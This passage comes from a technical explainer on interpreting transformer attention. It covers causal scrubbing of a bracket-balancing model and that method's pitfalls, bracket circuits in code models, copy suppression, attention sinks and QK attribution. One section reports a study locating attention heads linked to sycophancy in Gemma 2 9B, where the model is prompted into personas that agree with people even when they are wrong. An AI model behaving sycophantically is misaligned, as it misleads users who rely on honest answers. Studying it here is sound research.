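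The horizon test needs an MLP for a different reason. In "(()))(", the values of $2p_i - 1$ are 0, −1/5, −1/2, −1/3, 0 and 1. The last position fails, but the average over the string is slightly below zero, so a later head that averaged these values would miss the failure. If a neuron first sets the negative values to zero, they can no longer cancel out the failure. These examples show what an MLP could do, but the team did not trace the individual neurons.

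Three later heads then collect the results at position 0:

- **Heads 1.0 and 2.0** copy the result of the count test from position 1.
- **Head 2.1** looks over all positions for a horizon failure, and in practice attends mostly to the positions that fail.

An early check showed that this explanation was too simple. For each string, the team measured how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 pushed the answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". The results for balanced strings were as expected. But head 2.0 should accept strings that fail only the horizon test, and it pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of them. Head 2.1 also missed some strings that fail both tests.

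### Testing the account by swapping

Causal scrubbing turns an explanation like this into many predictions about which outputs can be swapped. If a head's output carries only the result of the count test, we should be able to replace its output on one string with its output on any other string that gets the same result. If a component doesn't matter, we should be able to replace its output with its output on any string at all. The method makes all these swaps at once and measures how much worse the model performs.

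Suppose the hypothesis is simply that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 carries the horizon test and nothing else that feeds the answer directly matters. One round goes like this:

1. Pick a reference string at random, say "(())". The final answer will be scored against its label, "balanced".
2. For head 1.0, pick a random string with the same count result, such as "())(", and take the head's output on that string. Do the same for head 2.0 with another string.
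3. For head 2.1, pick a string with the same horizon result, such as "()()()", and take its output there.
4. For everything else that feeds the answer directly, pick any string at all.
5. Combine these outputs, let the model's final step produce an answer, and compute the loss, which is large when the model is confidently wrong.

The team repeated this for 2,000 reference strings. Testing more detailed hypotheses requires further swaps inside the earlier ones. For example, to test the claim that head 2.0 gets its result from head 0.0, the experimenter has to recompute head 2.0's output rather than copy it from another string. The recomputation uses head 0.0's output at position 1 from a string with the same count result, and unrelated strings for the inputs that supposedly don't matter.

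Redwood Research swaps in outputs from real strings rather than zeros or averages because it is testing the claim that an output carries no relevant information. Zeroing can make a component's information look more important than it is, as with the first MLP in Fittschen and colleagues' model. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes the opposite error, using an invented model that normally relies on a component M2 but learned in training to fall back on another component whenever M2 was switched off. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback, so M2 looks irrelevant. Swapping in M2's output from another input doesn't trigger the fallback, so the model's performance drops.

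To summarise the result, the team used

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, 0.0003. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the answers among the strings, 4.30. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one unrelated to the model should score about 0%.

### How the account scored

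| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As in the row above, and they get this from head 0.0 and the first bracket | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| First-bracket check included, and head 2.1 reads a separate verdict at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
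| The same, with head 0.0's attention pattern corrected | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Whole account, with both corrections | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% came from accounting for the first bracket. The string ")(()" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but can't be balanced because it starts with a closing bracket. Under the first hypothesis, head 2.0's output on this string could replace its output on "(())". But head 2.0 appears to be sensitive to the first bracket, so the swap introduces evidence of imbalance and the model gets a balanced string wrong. Once the team ruled out such swaps, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

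The improvement from 77% to 84% is the most relevant one for reading attention patterns. Head 0.0 isn't perfectly even. It also gives some attention to earlier positions, so it computes

$$p_i^{\text{adj}} = b\, p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\, p_i$$

where $b$ is the total weight on earlier positions and $p_{\text{before}}$ is the share of opening brackets among them. Take nine opening brackets followed by one closing bracket. From the ninth position on, the share is 1/2, which passes. If the head puts 40% of its attention on the eight opening brackets before that position, it computes $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, which looks like a failure. Under the idealised pattern, causal scrubbing could use this position as a stand-in for a pass, and head 2.1 would raise a false alarm.

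The corrected share still gives the right answer for the string as a whole. When the counts are equal, a surplus of opening brackets after some point means a shortage before it. The head gives each later position more weight than each earlier one, so the surplus outweighs the shortage. Strings with unequal counts fail the count test anyway. The team's first reading of the plot was therefore close enough to identify a workable algorithm, but it lost seven points by ignoring a small amount of attention.

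Some of the remaining shortfall comes from how strict the test of head 2.1 is. It draws a separate string for each of up to 40 positions, and one false alarm can change the answer. If each of these strings had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, a balanced string of 40 brackets would have a 55% chance of at least one ($1 - 0.98^{40}$). In the 77% version, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61, which fits this explanation.

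The scores fall as the hypothesis gets more specific, from 93% for what the three heads carry to 72% for how they get it. This is normal, since a more detailed claim permits more swaps and has more chances to be wrong. The losses of the two detailed halves roughly add up to the loss of the whole. The team concludes that the account is reasonable but subtly wrong in several places. One probable omission is head 1.1, which seems to detect some horizon failures and pass them to position 1, where head 2.0 reads them. That would explain why head 2.0 so often rejected strings it should have accepted.

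### What the scores can't distinguish

The team tested the hypothesis that head 0.0 doesn't matter to heads 1.0 and 2.0 by replacing its output on those paths with its output on a random string. The model still recovered 84%, compared with 88% when the replacement had to agree on the count test. So the central claim about how the count test gets its information accounts for only four points of the score. The rest comes from what the random replacement leaves in place, mainly head 2.1 and the check on the first bracket. Most unbalanced strings fail more than one test, so a model can lose one test and still get most answers right.

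The same overlap makes it hard to tell a correct feature from one that is almost correct. From the first result of 88% alone, nobody would have known that the first-bracket check was missing. The team expects that its other claims also leave out similar details.

Some scores rose without the explanation getting better. Starting from the 77% version, the team split the input to head 2.1 into parts and took each relevant part from a different string that had the same verdict at that position. This hypothesis is more specific, so the score should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose to 84%. This is probably because a false alarm depends on several parts of the same string together, and mixing parts from different strings removes it. The team rejected the improvement as unjustified. They suggested letting an adversary choose any swap the hypothesis allows, including taking all the parts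 from one string, which brings back the 77% version.

A plainly false hypothesis can even score 100%. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues give a simple example in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, where they applied the method to small programs whose workings they already knew. One program adds up a list of numbers but mistakenly adds 2 to the result, so its error is always 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores this number, which permits swapping it at random:

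| Swap of the last number | How often | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers all of the loss. This can only happen when some swaps improve the answer, and the bracket model has almost no room to improve because its loss is already close to zero. The problem is more serious for language models, which are often wrong. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each input, where the cancellation would be obvious.

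They also point out that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two methods that always give the same result on the test data. For example, the hypothesis that one part of a model sorts a list covers every sorting algorithm. Likewise, the 93% score for the three heads supports a claim about what information they carry, but not about how the model computes it.

### Worse than a constant guess

The loss-recovered scale is also easy to misread because 0% corresponds to a very high loss. This baseline comes from shuffling the bracket model's answers, which makes it wrong on 39% of strings, and the model is so confident that each wrong answer adds a very high loss. *Causal scrubbing* defends the baseline in its appendix, arguing that the aim is to explain the model's guesses, and that someone with no explanation could only say the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated. But it also warns that the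 percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

For the bracket model, for example, a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of 0.573, which is a score of about 87% on the same scale. The full explanation scores 72%, with a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high. Both versions that break head 2.1 down by position also do worse than the constant guess, as does the test with a random replacement for head 0.0.

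One team member raised this point after publication, conceded that the write-up should have included the comparison, and argued that the explanation was still meaningful. The scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The team member expected that rescaling its confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. Tao Lin, a co-author, was less convinced and replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers this bad without a very extensive justification.

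The accuracy figures support the first view. A constant guess of "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time, and the scrubbed model for the whole account is right 82% of the time, so it keeps some information about the reference string. But eight points above a constant guess is a much weaker result than "72% of the loss recovered" suggests, and the team did not report carrying out the rescaling. A member of the team later expressed regret, on the discussion page for Redwood Research's main write-up, at having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers.

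The individual claims don't all have equal support. The formula for head 0.0 rests on direct measurements of its attention and its OV circuit, and the roles of the three later heads scored well above the constant guess. How head 2.1 gets its information is much less certain. The method's main contribution here was probably in the comparisons between versions, which exposed specific mistakes, more than in any single score. (The team also applied it to induction heads in a small language model.)

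### Brackets in models trained on code

A model that writes Python uses a similar averaging method. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections and is easier to trace. One of these models must close a list with either one square bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends almost evenly to all the text so far and averages a signal that is active only at opening brackets. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to the average through its softmax, a job done by the MLPs in Redwood Research's account. When the average is low, the head attends to a default position. When the average is high enough, the head attends elsewhere and makes the double bracket more likely.

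The sparse model's head averages over all tokens, so the account predicts that the model can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one among 10 gives 0.1. The bracket classifier's account makes no such prediction, because Redwood's head compares opening brackets with closing ones and its threshold of 1/2 works at any length. Gao and colleagues found that the sparse model does fail to close nested lists properly when they are long enough, as do ordinary models of similar ability. They also got the sparse model to close a flat list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

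These predicted failures are good evidence for the algorithm, because an explanation that only fit the original examples would be unlikely to predict them. But they don't confirm every step. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits mainly by replacing everything outside the circuits with average values, and they think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

Larger models may not have a single bracket mechanism. *SMolLM* (2026) describes two small models that write molecules as text, in a notation that uses brackets. In the larger one, ablating a single head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 points and left other errors unchanged. In the smaller one, no head was comparably important, and the most important head changed when training started from different random weights.

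*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) identifies a five-stage circuit for matching four types of bracket in Pythia-1B. The model predicts the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. But 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point, so much of the apparent failure comes from continuing the text instead of closing the bracket. The model ranks the right closing bracket first 86% of the time when the choice is limited to the four closing brackets.

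### Sound and faulty components

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on lines of Python that end inside one to four nested function calls. The tokenizers have a separate token for each number of closing brackets up to four, so the model has to predict the right one in a single step. All seven models were perfect with one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

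Rai and colleagues then looked at each attention head and MLP neuron separately. They multiplied each one's output by the model's output matrix and checked which of the four tokens it promoted most. Most of the useful components were reliable for only one number of brackets. A few worked for several, and they call the mechanisms behind these "sound". One head in CodeLlama 7B, a model trained on code, was almost perfect for all four numbers, better than the whole model's average of 96%. It attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open.

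Other components add noise. One CodeLlama neuron promotes ")" when its activation has one sign and both ")))" and "))))" when it has the other, so it can't promote four brackets without also promoting three. Components that promoted the right token generally tended to promote wrong ones too, so the model's choice depends on the sum of many components' outputs. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because faulty components outweigh the sound ones already there.

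To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy with three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening twenty heads in three larger models did little harm to their general coding ability.

The result shows that the models contain enough information to choose correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the sound heads count brackets. The test prompts and the prompts for ranking the heads used the same four templates, one for each number of brackets, and only a three-digit number varied within each template. A head could therefore do well by recognising the templates. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effectiveness.

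They also looked only at components that affect the output directly, which leaves out the earlier steps that Redwood Research tried to cover in its full account. In Pythia-6.9B, two separate sets of four heads could each raise accuracy to about 100%, so finding one set that works doesn't rule out another. Strengthening heads that are important for the task can also lower accuracy. With its ten best heads strengthened, GPT-2 Medium reached about 100% accuracy with four brackets. When Rai and colleagues also strengthened five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%.

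## What does an attention pattern leave out, and how can it be recovered?

A plot of the bracket classifier's main attention head doesn't show that the head contrasts opening with closing brackets. Likewise, attention patterns in language models show where a head attends, but not why it attends there, what it writes, whether its output matters, or what information the attended position holds by that layer.

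### Attending to a word and making it less likely

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. In one example, the text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but components in earlier layers predict "love", copying a word that is already in the text. From "and", the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". A head that copied "love" into the prediction could have the same attention pattern, so a researcher can't tell from the pattern alone whether the head makes "love" more or less likely.

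The head's weights can show what it writes when it attends to a token, which the attention pattern leaves out. McDougall and colleagues calculated this for every token in the vocabulary, assuming the head attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most, out of about 50,000. The result was similar on real text, where a token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

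They also tested what the head responds to, using the vector that represents predicting a given token as the query and the early-layer vectors of all tokens as keys. The matching token got the highest score for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of the predicted one. So the head attends to earlier copies of whatever token the model is predicting, and a researcher who looked only at the input tokens would not see the prediction that triggers it.

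To measure how much of the head this explains, they deleted everything it does except copy suppression and compared the damage with removing its direct effect on the output altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from their original values. Applying both restrictions preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2%, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is in what the head writes. The account also doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

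Copy suppression also makes ablation harder to interpret, because it can make the removed head look less important than it is. In sentences that mention John and Mary and end with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", three main heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name, "John". When McDougall and colleagues removed these heads, later components partly made up for the loss. About 39% of this compensation came from two suppression heads, which had less to suppress once those three heads were no longer copying the name.

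### Attention sinks

Researchers call the default position where heads put spare attention, usually the first token, an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this one token. (They also give 80% as the share of heads with strong sinks, which is a different quantity.)

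One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows one use of a sink. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream unless there is an apostrophe. As in the earlier example, where a token with 0.9 of the attention contributed less than one with 0.1, high attention does not mean a large contribution, though here the mismatch is harmless.

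The identity of the first token may not matter at all. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran GPT-2 small on 40-token texts and measured how much attention the second half of each text paid to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. They then made various changes to the model:

| Change | Attention to the first position |
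|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Zero the first token's own vector, keeping its position vector | 0.56 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.02 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.25 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.28 |
| Stop keys from reading three coordinates where the first position has extreme values | 0.37 |
| Stop keys from reading three random coordinates | 0.56 |

The attention sink depends on the first position, which the first MLP turns into a vector with a few extreme values. The query bias then raises that position's score by the same amount whatever the current token is. So heavy attention from GPT-2 to "It" at the start of a passage is very weak evidence that the word "It" matters. Kamoda and colleagues found a different mechanism in the first layer, where the sink depends on the variance of the position's vector.

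Many newer models have no query biases and still develop sinks, so the mechanism can't be the same in every model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes another mechanism, in which a few early MLPs give certain tokens extreme values and normalisation then turns those tokens into nearly identical vectors. Their keys are almost constant across prompts, and any head whose queries align with that key will attend to them.

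If sink heads write little, removing them should do little harm. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing the heads with the most attention on the first token consistently had almost no effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The main exceptions were in Llama's early layers, where removing heads with fairly high sink scores sometimes did affect the score.

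Heads that seem dispensable one at a time clearly contribute something together. When Sok and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama's heads, starting with the strongest sinks, average accuracy on eight tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. The sink token may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, cites an analysis which found that this token encodes global information that affects the output.

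### A large shift in attention with no effect

A natural way to find the heads responsible for a behaviour is to look for those whose attention changes most when the behaviour appears. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tried this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. They gave Gemma 2 9B 948 situations involving social pressure. In each, the model played a neutral persona and three sycophantic ones: one that agreed out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They then examined 96 heads in six layers.

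Head 12 of layer 26 had the largest shift in attention under all three sycophantic personas, but removing the head barely changed the model's output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift results from the persona, which the residual stream already encodes, and does not cause the sycophantic reply.

That may be right, but the evidence only shows that the model doesn't need this head while the others are working. Elsewhere in the study, removing the six highest-priority heads together had only 17–24% of the effect of removing each one separately, added up, which Jain and colleagues attribute to heads compensating for each other. Removing a single head could have no effect for the same reason.

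They also report the opposite case. Head 7 of layer 30 scored as the most specific to sycophancy in the ablations, but it didn't stand out on any of their six metrics, four of which measure where a head attends and how sharply, and one the size of its output. This example is less secure. Their specificity score divides the damage from zeroing a head by the damage from replacing its output with an average. They take a high score to mean that the average can't stand in for the head, but the score is high when the average does relatively little damage, which suggests that it can. Better evidence is that zeroing this head disrupted the warm persona 2.3 times as much as the other two.

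### What a position holds after several layers

Past the first layer, a position also holds whatever earlier heads have written to it. Barbero and colleagues put a bound on how much a change to the token at position $i$ can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,\,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,\,k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,\,i}$$

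Here $x_j^{(L)}$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $L$, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar a$ is the total attention weight from one position to another, summed over heads, with a constant added when the two positions are the same. The sum covers every route by which information can get from $i$ to $j$. Suppose position 5 gives a weight of 0.5 to position 2 in the first layer, and position 9 gives 0.4 to position 5 in the second. This route contributes 0.2, even if position 9 never attends to position 2. (The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can also change where heads attend.)

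The number of routes grows quickly with depth. Barbero and colleagues examined the effect in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how the vectors at other positions changed from layer to layer. The change spread much further when they removed the special token at the start of the text. They argue that attention sinks exist because a head that attends mostly to the first token mixes the other tokens together less, which helps to keep their vectors distinct. The comparison is suggestive, but Gemma learned to rely on its start token, and removing it may disrupt the model in other ways.

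The column labels in an attention plot become less reliable in deeper layers. A middle-layer head that attends to "a" may be responding to something unrelated to the word "a".

### QK attribution

To find out what a head is responding to, researchers need to break its attention scores down into parts they can interpret. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with sparse autoencoders, which describe each residual stream vector as a sum of a few active features:

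$$x_i = \sum_q f_q(x_i)\, d_q + r_i$$

Here $d_q$ is the direction of feature $q$, $f_q(x_i)$ is how active it is at position $i$, and $r_i$ is everything else, namely a constant bias and the autoencoder's error. Putting this into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_q \sum_k f_q(x_i)\, f_k(x_j)\; d_q\, W_{QK}\, d_k^\top \;+\; \text{terms with } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

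Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the position that receives information with one at the position that supplies it. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs account for the score. The score can be split this way because, unlike the final attention weight, it is linear in each of the two vectors. With rotary position embeddings, $W_{QK}$ depends on the distance between the positions, but the same approach applies.

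Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, from *Circuit Tracing*, could not show any of this because they held the attention patterns fixed. Each arrow in these graphs represents one feature's influence on another, and fixing the patterns keeps these influences linear. The graphs also summed the contributions of all heads, so readers could not tell which heads carried a given influence.

Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate each head's share of every arrow. This is impractical between distant layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. They avoid this by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer. Several heads in that layer may still share an arrow, but there are no chains of heads to trace. However, with this method, influences passing through MLPs are no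 longer linear, which makes those parts of the graph more specific to the prompt.

#### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph for this prompt had a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which means only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

QK attribution shows two reasons why the heads attend to "Sally". They tend to attend to names in general, and they also match more specifically with a feature for names of aunts and uncles. To test the second reason, Kamath and colleagues took the heads that carried most of the information, about 3–10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally". They changed the feature only when calculating the attention scores, so the heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. When they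 removed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

The "Sally" position gets this feature in an earlier step, when other heads attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". In the textbook induction circuit, a previous-token head attends one token back whatever the tokens are. Here, the attention scores came mostly from a match between "first name" features and features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Position probably matters too, but Kamath and colleagues set its effect aside. An attention plot would show a head attending one token back in both the textbook circuit and this one.

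A head's score can also have several independent sources. When the name in the prompt was changed to "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended with "Aunt Mary", the heads matched a "Mary" feature with a "token after Mary" feature and, separately, one aunt-or-uncle feature with another.

#### Choosing an answer

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It chose B, and again the old graph showed little more than an arrow from "B" to "B", which doesn't explain how the heads picked out B from the three options.

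The attributions pointed to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The heads involved tend to attend to this feature by default because of the query-side bias, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature on option B, alone or while adding it to option A or C, and they consider the mechanism validated by how the model's answer changed. They couldn't work out how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because the autoencoder's errors obscured the earlier steps.

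In another case, the crucial information was which heads were attending. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. For both questions, information flows from "banana" to the colour word, and the features at "banana" don't explain the difference. One set of heads attends when the colour fits the object, and another set attends when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

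### Two heads from the middle layers

Each of these cases explains a head on one prompt. Luger and colleagues used the same method to study what a head does in general, and it works well for some heads. One attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The attribution pairs a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after that sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The standard induction score misses this match because it only counts repeated tokens. Two other heads in the middle layers were much harder to describe.

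#### The answer-selection head

The first is one of the heads that choose answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the passages where it attends most strongly contain such a question, and its attention patterns on those passages give only a vague idea of what it does. PCA had separated the line-width head's three jobs into clusters, but this head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud.

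In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, QK attribution indicated that the head matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce that content. The head then copied the content. However, the features involved were completely different in each case, so the head might have one general function or many specific ones.

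Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that landed nearby. They found various features that mark something as relevant. Most of these are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the key weights bring them close together, which suggests that the head treats them alike. The same search on the line-width head's year features found only other features about years.

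Their best guess is that the answer-selection head's only function is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, and doubt is reasonable because they looked at only a handful of examples. A description as loose as "attends to relevant content" would also fit almost anything, so nobody can use it to count exceptions in the data.

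#### The same-set suppression head

The other head attends mostly between places, people and teams, but it does not always link the ones that belong together. In one passage, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi never did.

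They then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's weights explain why. Luger and colleagues computed its query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities, then subtracted the average from each group. A country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act on them, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17. The head reverses the sign of this similarity, so it attends less to items from the same set.

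On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. In one passage, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which looks like noise. But the attribution for this pair of tokens had an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side. The passage is about a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian non-profit, before the "a". Luger and colleagues found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambia features at "a". The later head was responding to those features rather than to the word itself.

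They checked this by changing the country:

| Place in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

Same-set suppression predicts the drop for Zambia. But the median for other countries is much closer to Zambia's value than to Ivory Coast's, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the 0.87. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what the head does with places. Many of the head's strongest examples have no odd one out, and some aren't about places at all.

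### What the attributions still miss

**Competition between positions.** QK attribution explains one score at a time, but the softmax turns scores into weights by comparing them. Suppose a head sees only three tokens and gives A a score of 6, B a score of 3 and the start token a score of 0. B then gets a weight of about 0.05. If A is absent, B's weight rises to about 0.95, although its score and the feature products behind it are the same. A head could use this to attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B, but examining B's score alone would not reveal that rule. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for all positions, but they have to look for such effects by hand. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads work like this.

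It is unclear how often several heads share a behaviour. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained two versions of a transcoder, one limited to a single head for each feature and one that could use a mixture of heads. The single-head version needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. They took this as significant evidence that models spread features across heads. Luger and colleagues later wrote that they still suspect this but have no confirmed example in a real language model. Both statements can be true, because a better average fit doesn't identify any particular shared behaviour, and mixtures are also more flexible than single heads.

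**High-rank heads.** A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction. A head with 64 dimensions can match up to 64 independent pairs of directions, and its output can vary in as many ways. One head can therefore do several unrelated jobs and write each result in a different direction, so that later layers can separate them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple features that each match a single pair of directions. They couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction however many features they added. For the answer-selection head, even the right unit may be too complex to describe by listing pairs.

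### Other ways to take attention apart

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid sparse autoencoders. They choose a property in advance and compare queries and keys that match on it with ones that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

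Here $q$ and $k$ are the head's query and key, written as row vectors. If everything else is the same in both conditions, it cancels out, and a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ shows which directions the head uses for this property and how many there are.

In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a mixed list. Each category needed only one direction. Swapping the category information between two keys moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, and swapping random directions moved far less. For prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and ask where one of them is, heads used two or three directions for the order of the objects and nine or ten for their identity. These numbers are small compared with the size of a head, which is encouraging for the high-rank problem. But the researchers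 already knew to look for these properties, and part of the attention score remained unexplained.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) makes competition between positions easier to see. It starts from the same sum of feature pairs as QK attribution and turns it into rules about text. In GPT-2 small, one output feature of a first-layer head becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". Another responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The token "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature, so the feature partly encodes the absence of a word. The passages where the feature is most active wouldn't reveal this, because "twitter" isn't in them.

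They confirmed the effect for first-layer features by adding the distracting token to the start of texts. The more copies they added, the weaker the feature became. It is less certain how common such rules are, because they variously put the share of features affected at over a quarter, over a third and most. About 100 simple rules described a majority of features well, though results were worse in later layers. However, the test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate a feature's 100 strongest examples from examples where it was completely inactive.

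Other methods replace the attention layer's heads with a larger number of simpler units, only a few of which are active at once. Luger and colleagues compare three such methods, in which each unit writes in a single direction. This should separate the jobs of a polysemantic head and bring together a behaviour that several heads share. But it also splits a behaviour like copying, which can write any token, into a great many units.

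| Method | Where its attention patterns come from | Can it explain them? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs | The original model; the method only describes the result | No |
| Multi-token transcoders | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature | No |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | New QK circuits, which groups of features share | In principle, but the circuits are still high-rank |

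Lorsa is the only one of the three that computes its own attention patterns. This raises the same concern as transcoders do for MLPs, because a replacement can produce the right output in a different way from the original. Luger and colleagues suggest trying all three on a few early-layer heads that people already understand. The line-width head, which has three separate functions, would be a good candidate.

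## Can different attention patterns produce the same behaviour?

Different attention patterns can produce the same behaviour in at least some models, as researchers have known since 2019. How much this matters depends on whether the alternative patterns were inserted by hand into a trained model or learned by separately trained models that behave alike.

### The 2019 dispute

The debate began with text classifiers. Many papers at the time highlighted the words that received the most attention and presented them as the reason for a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this was justified.

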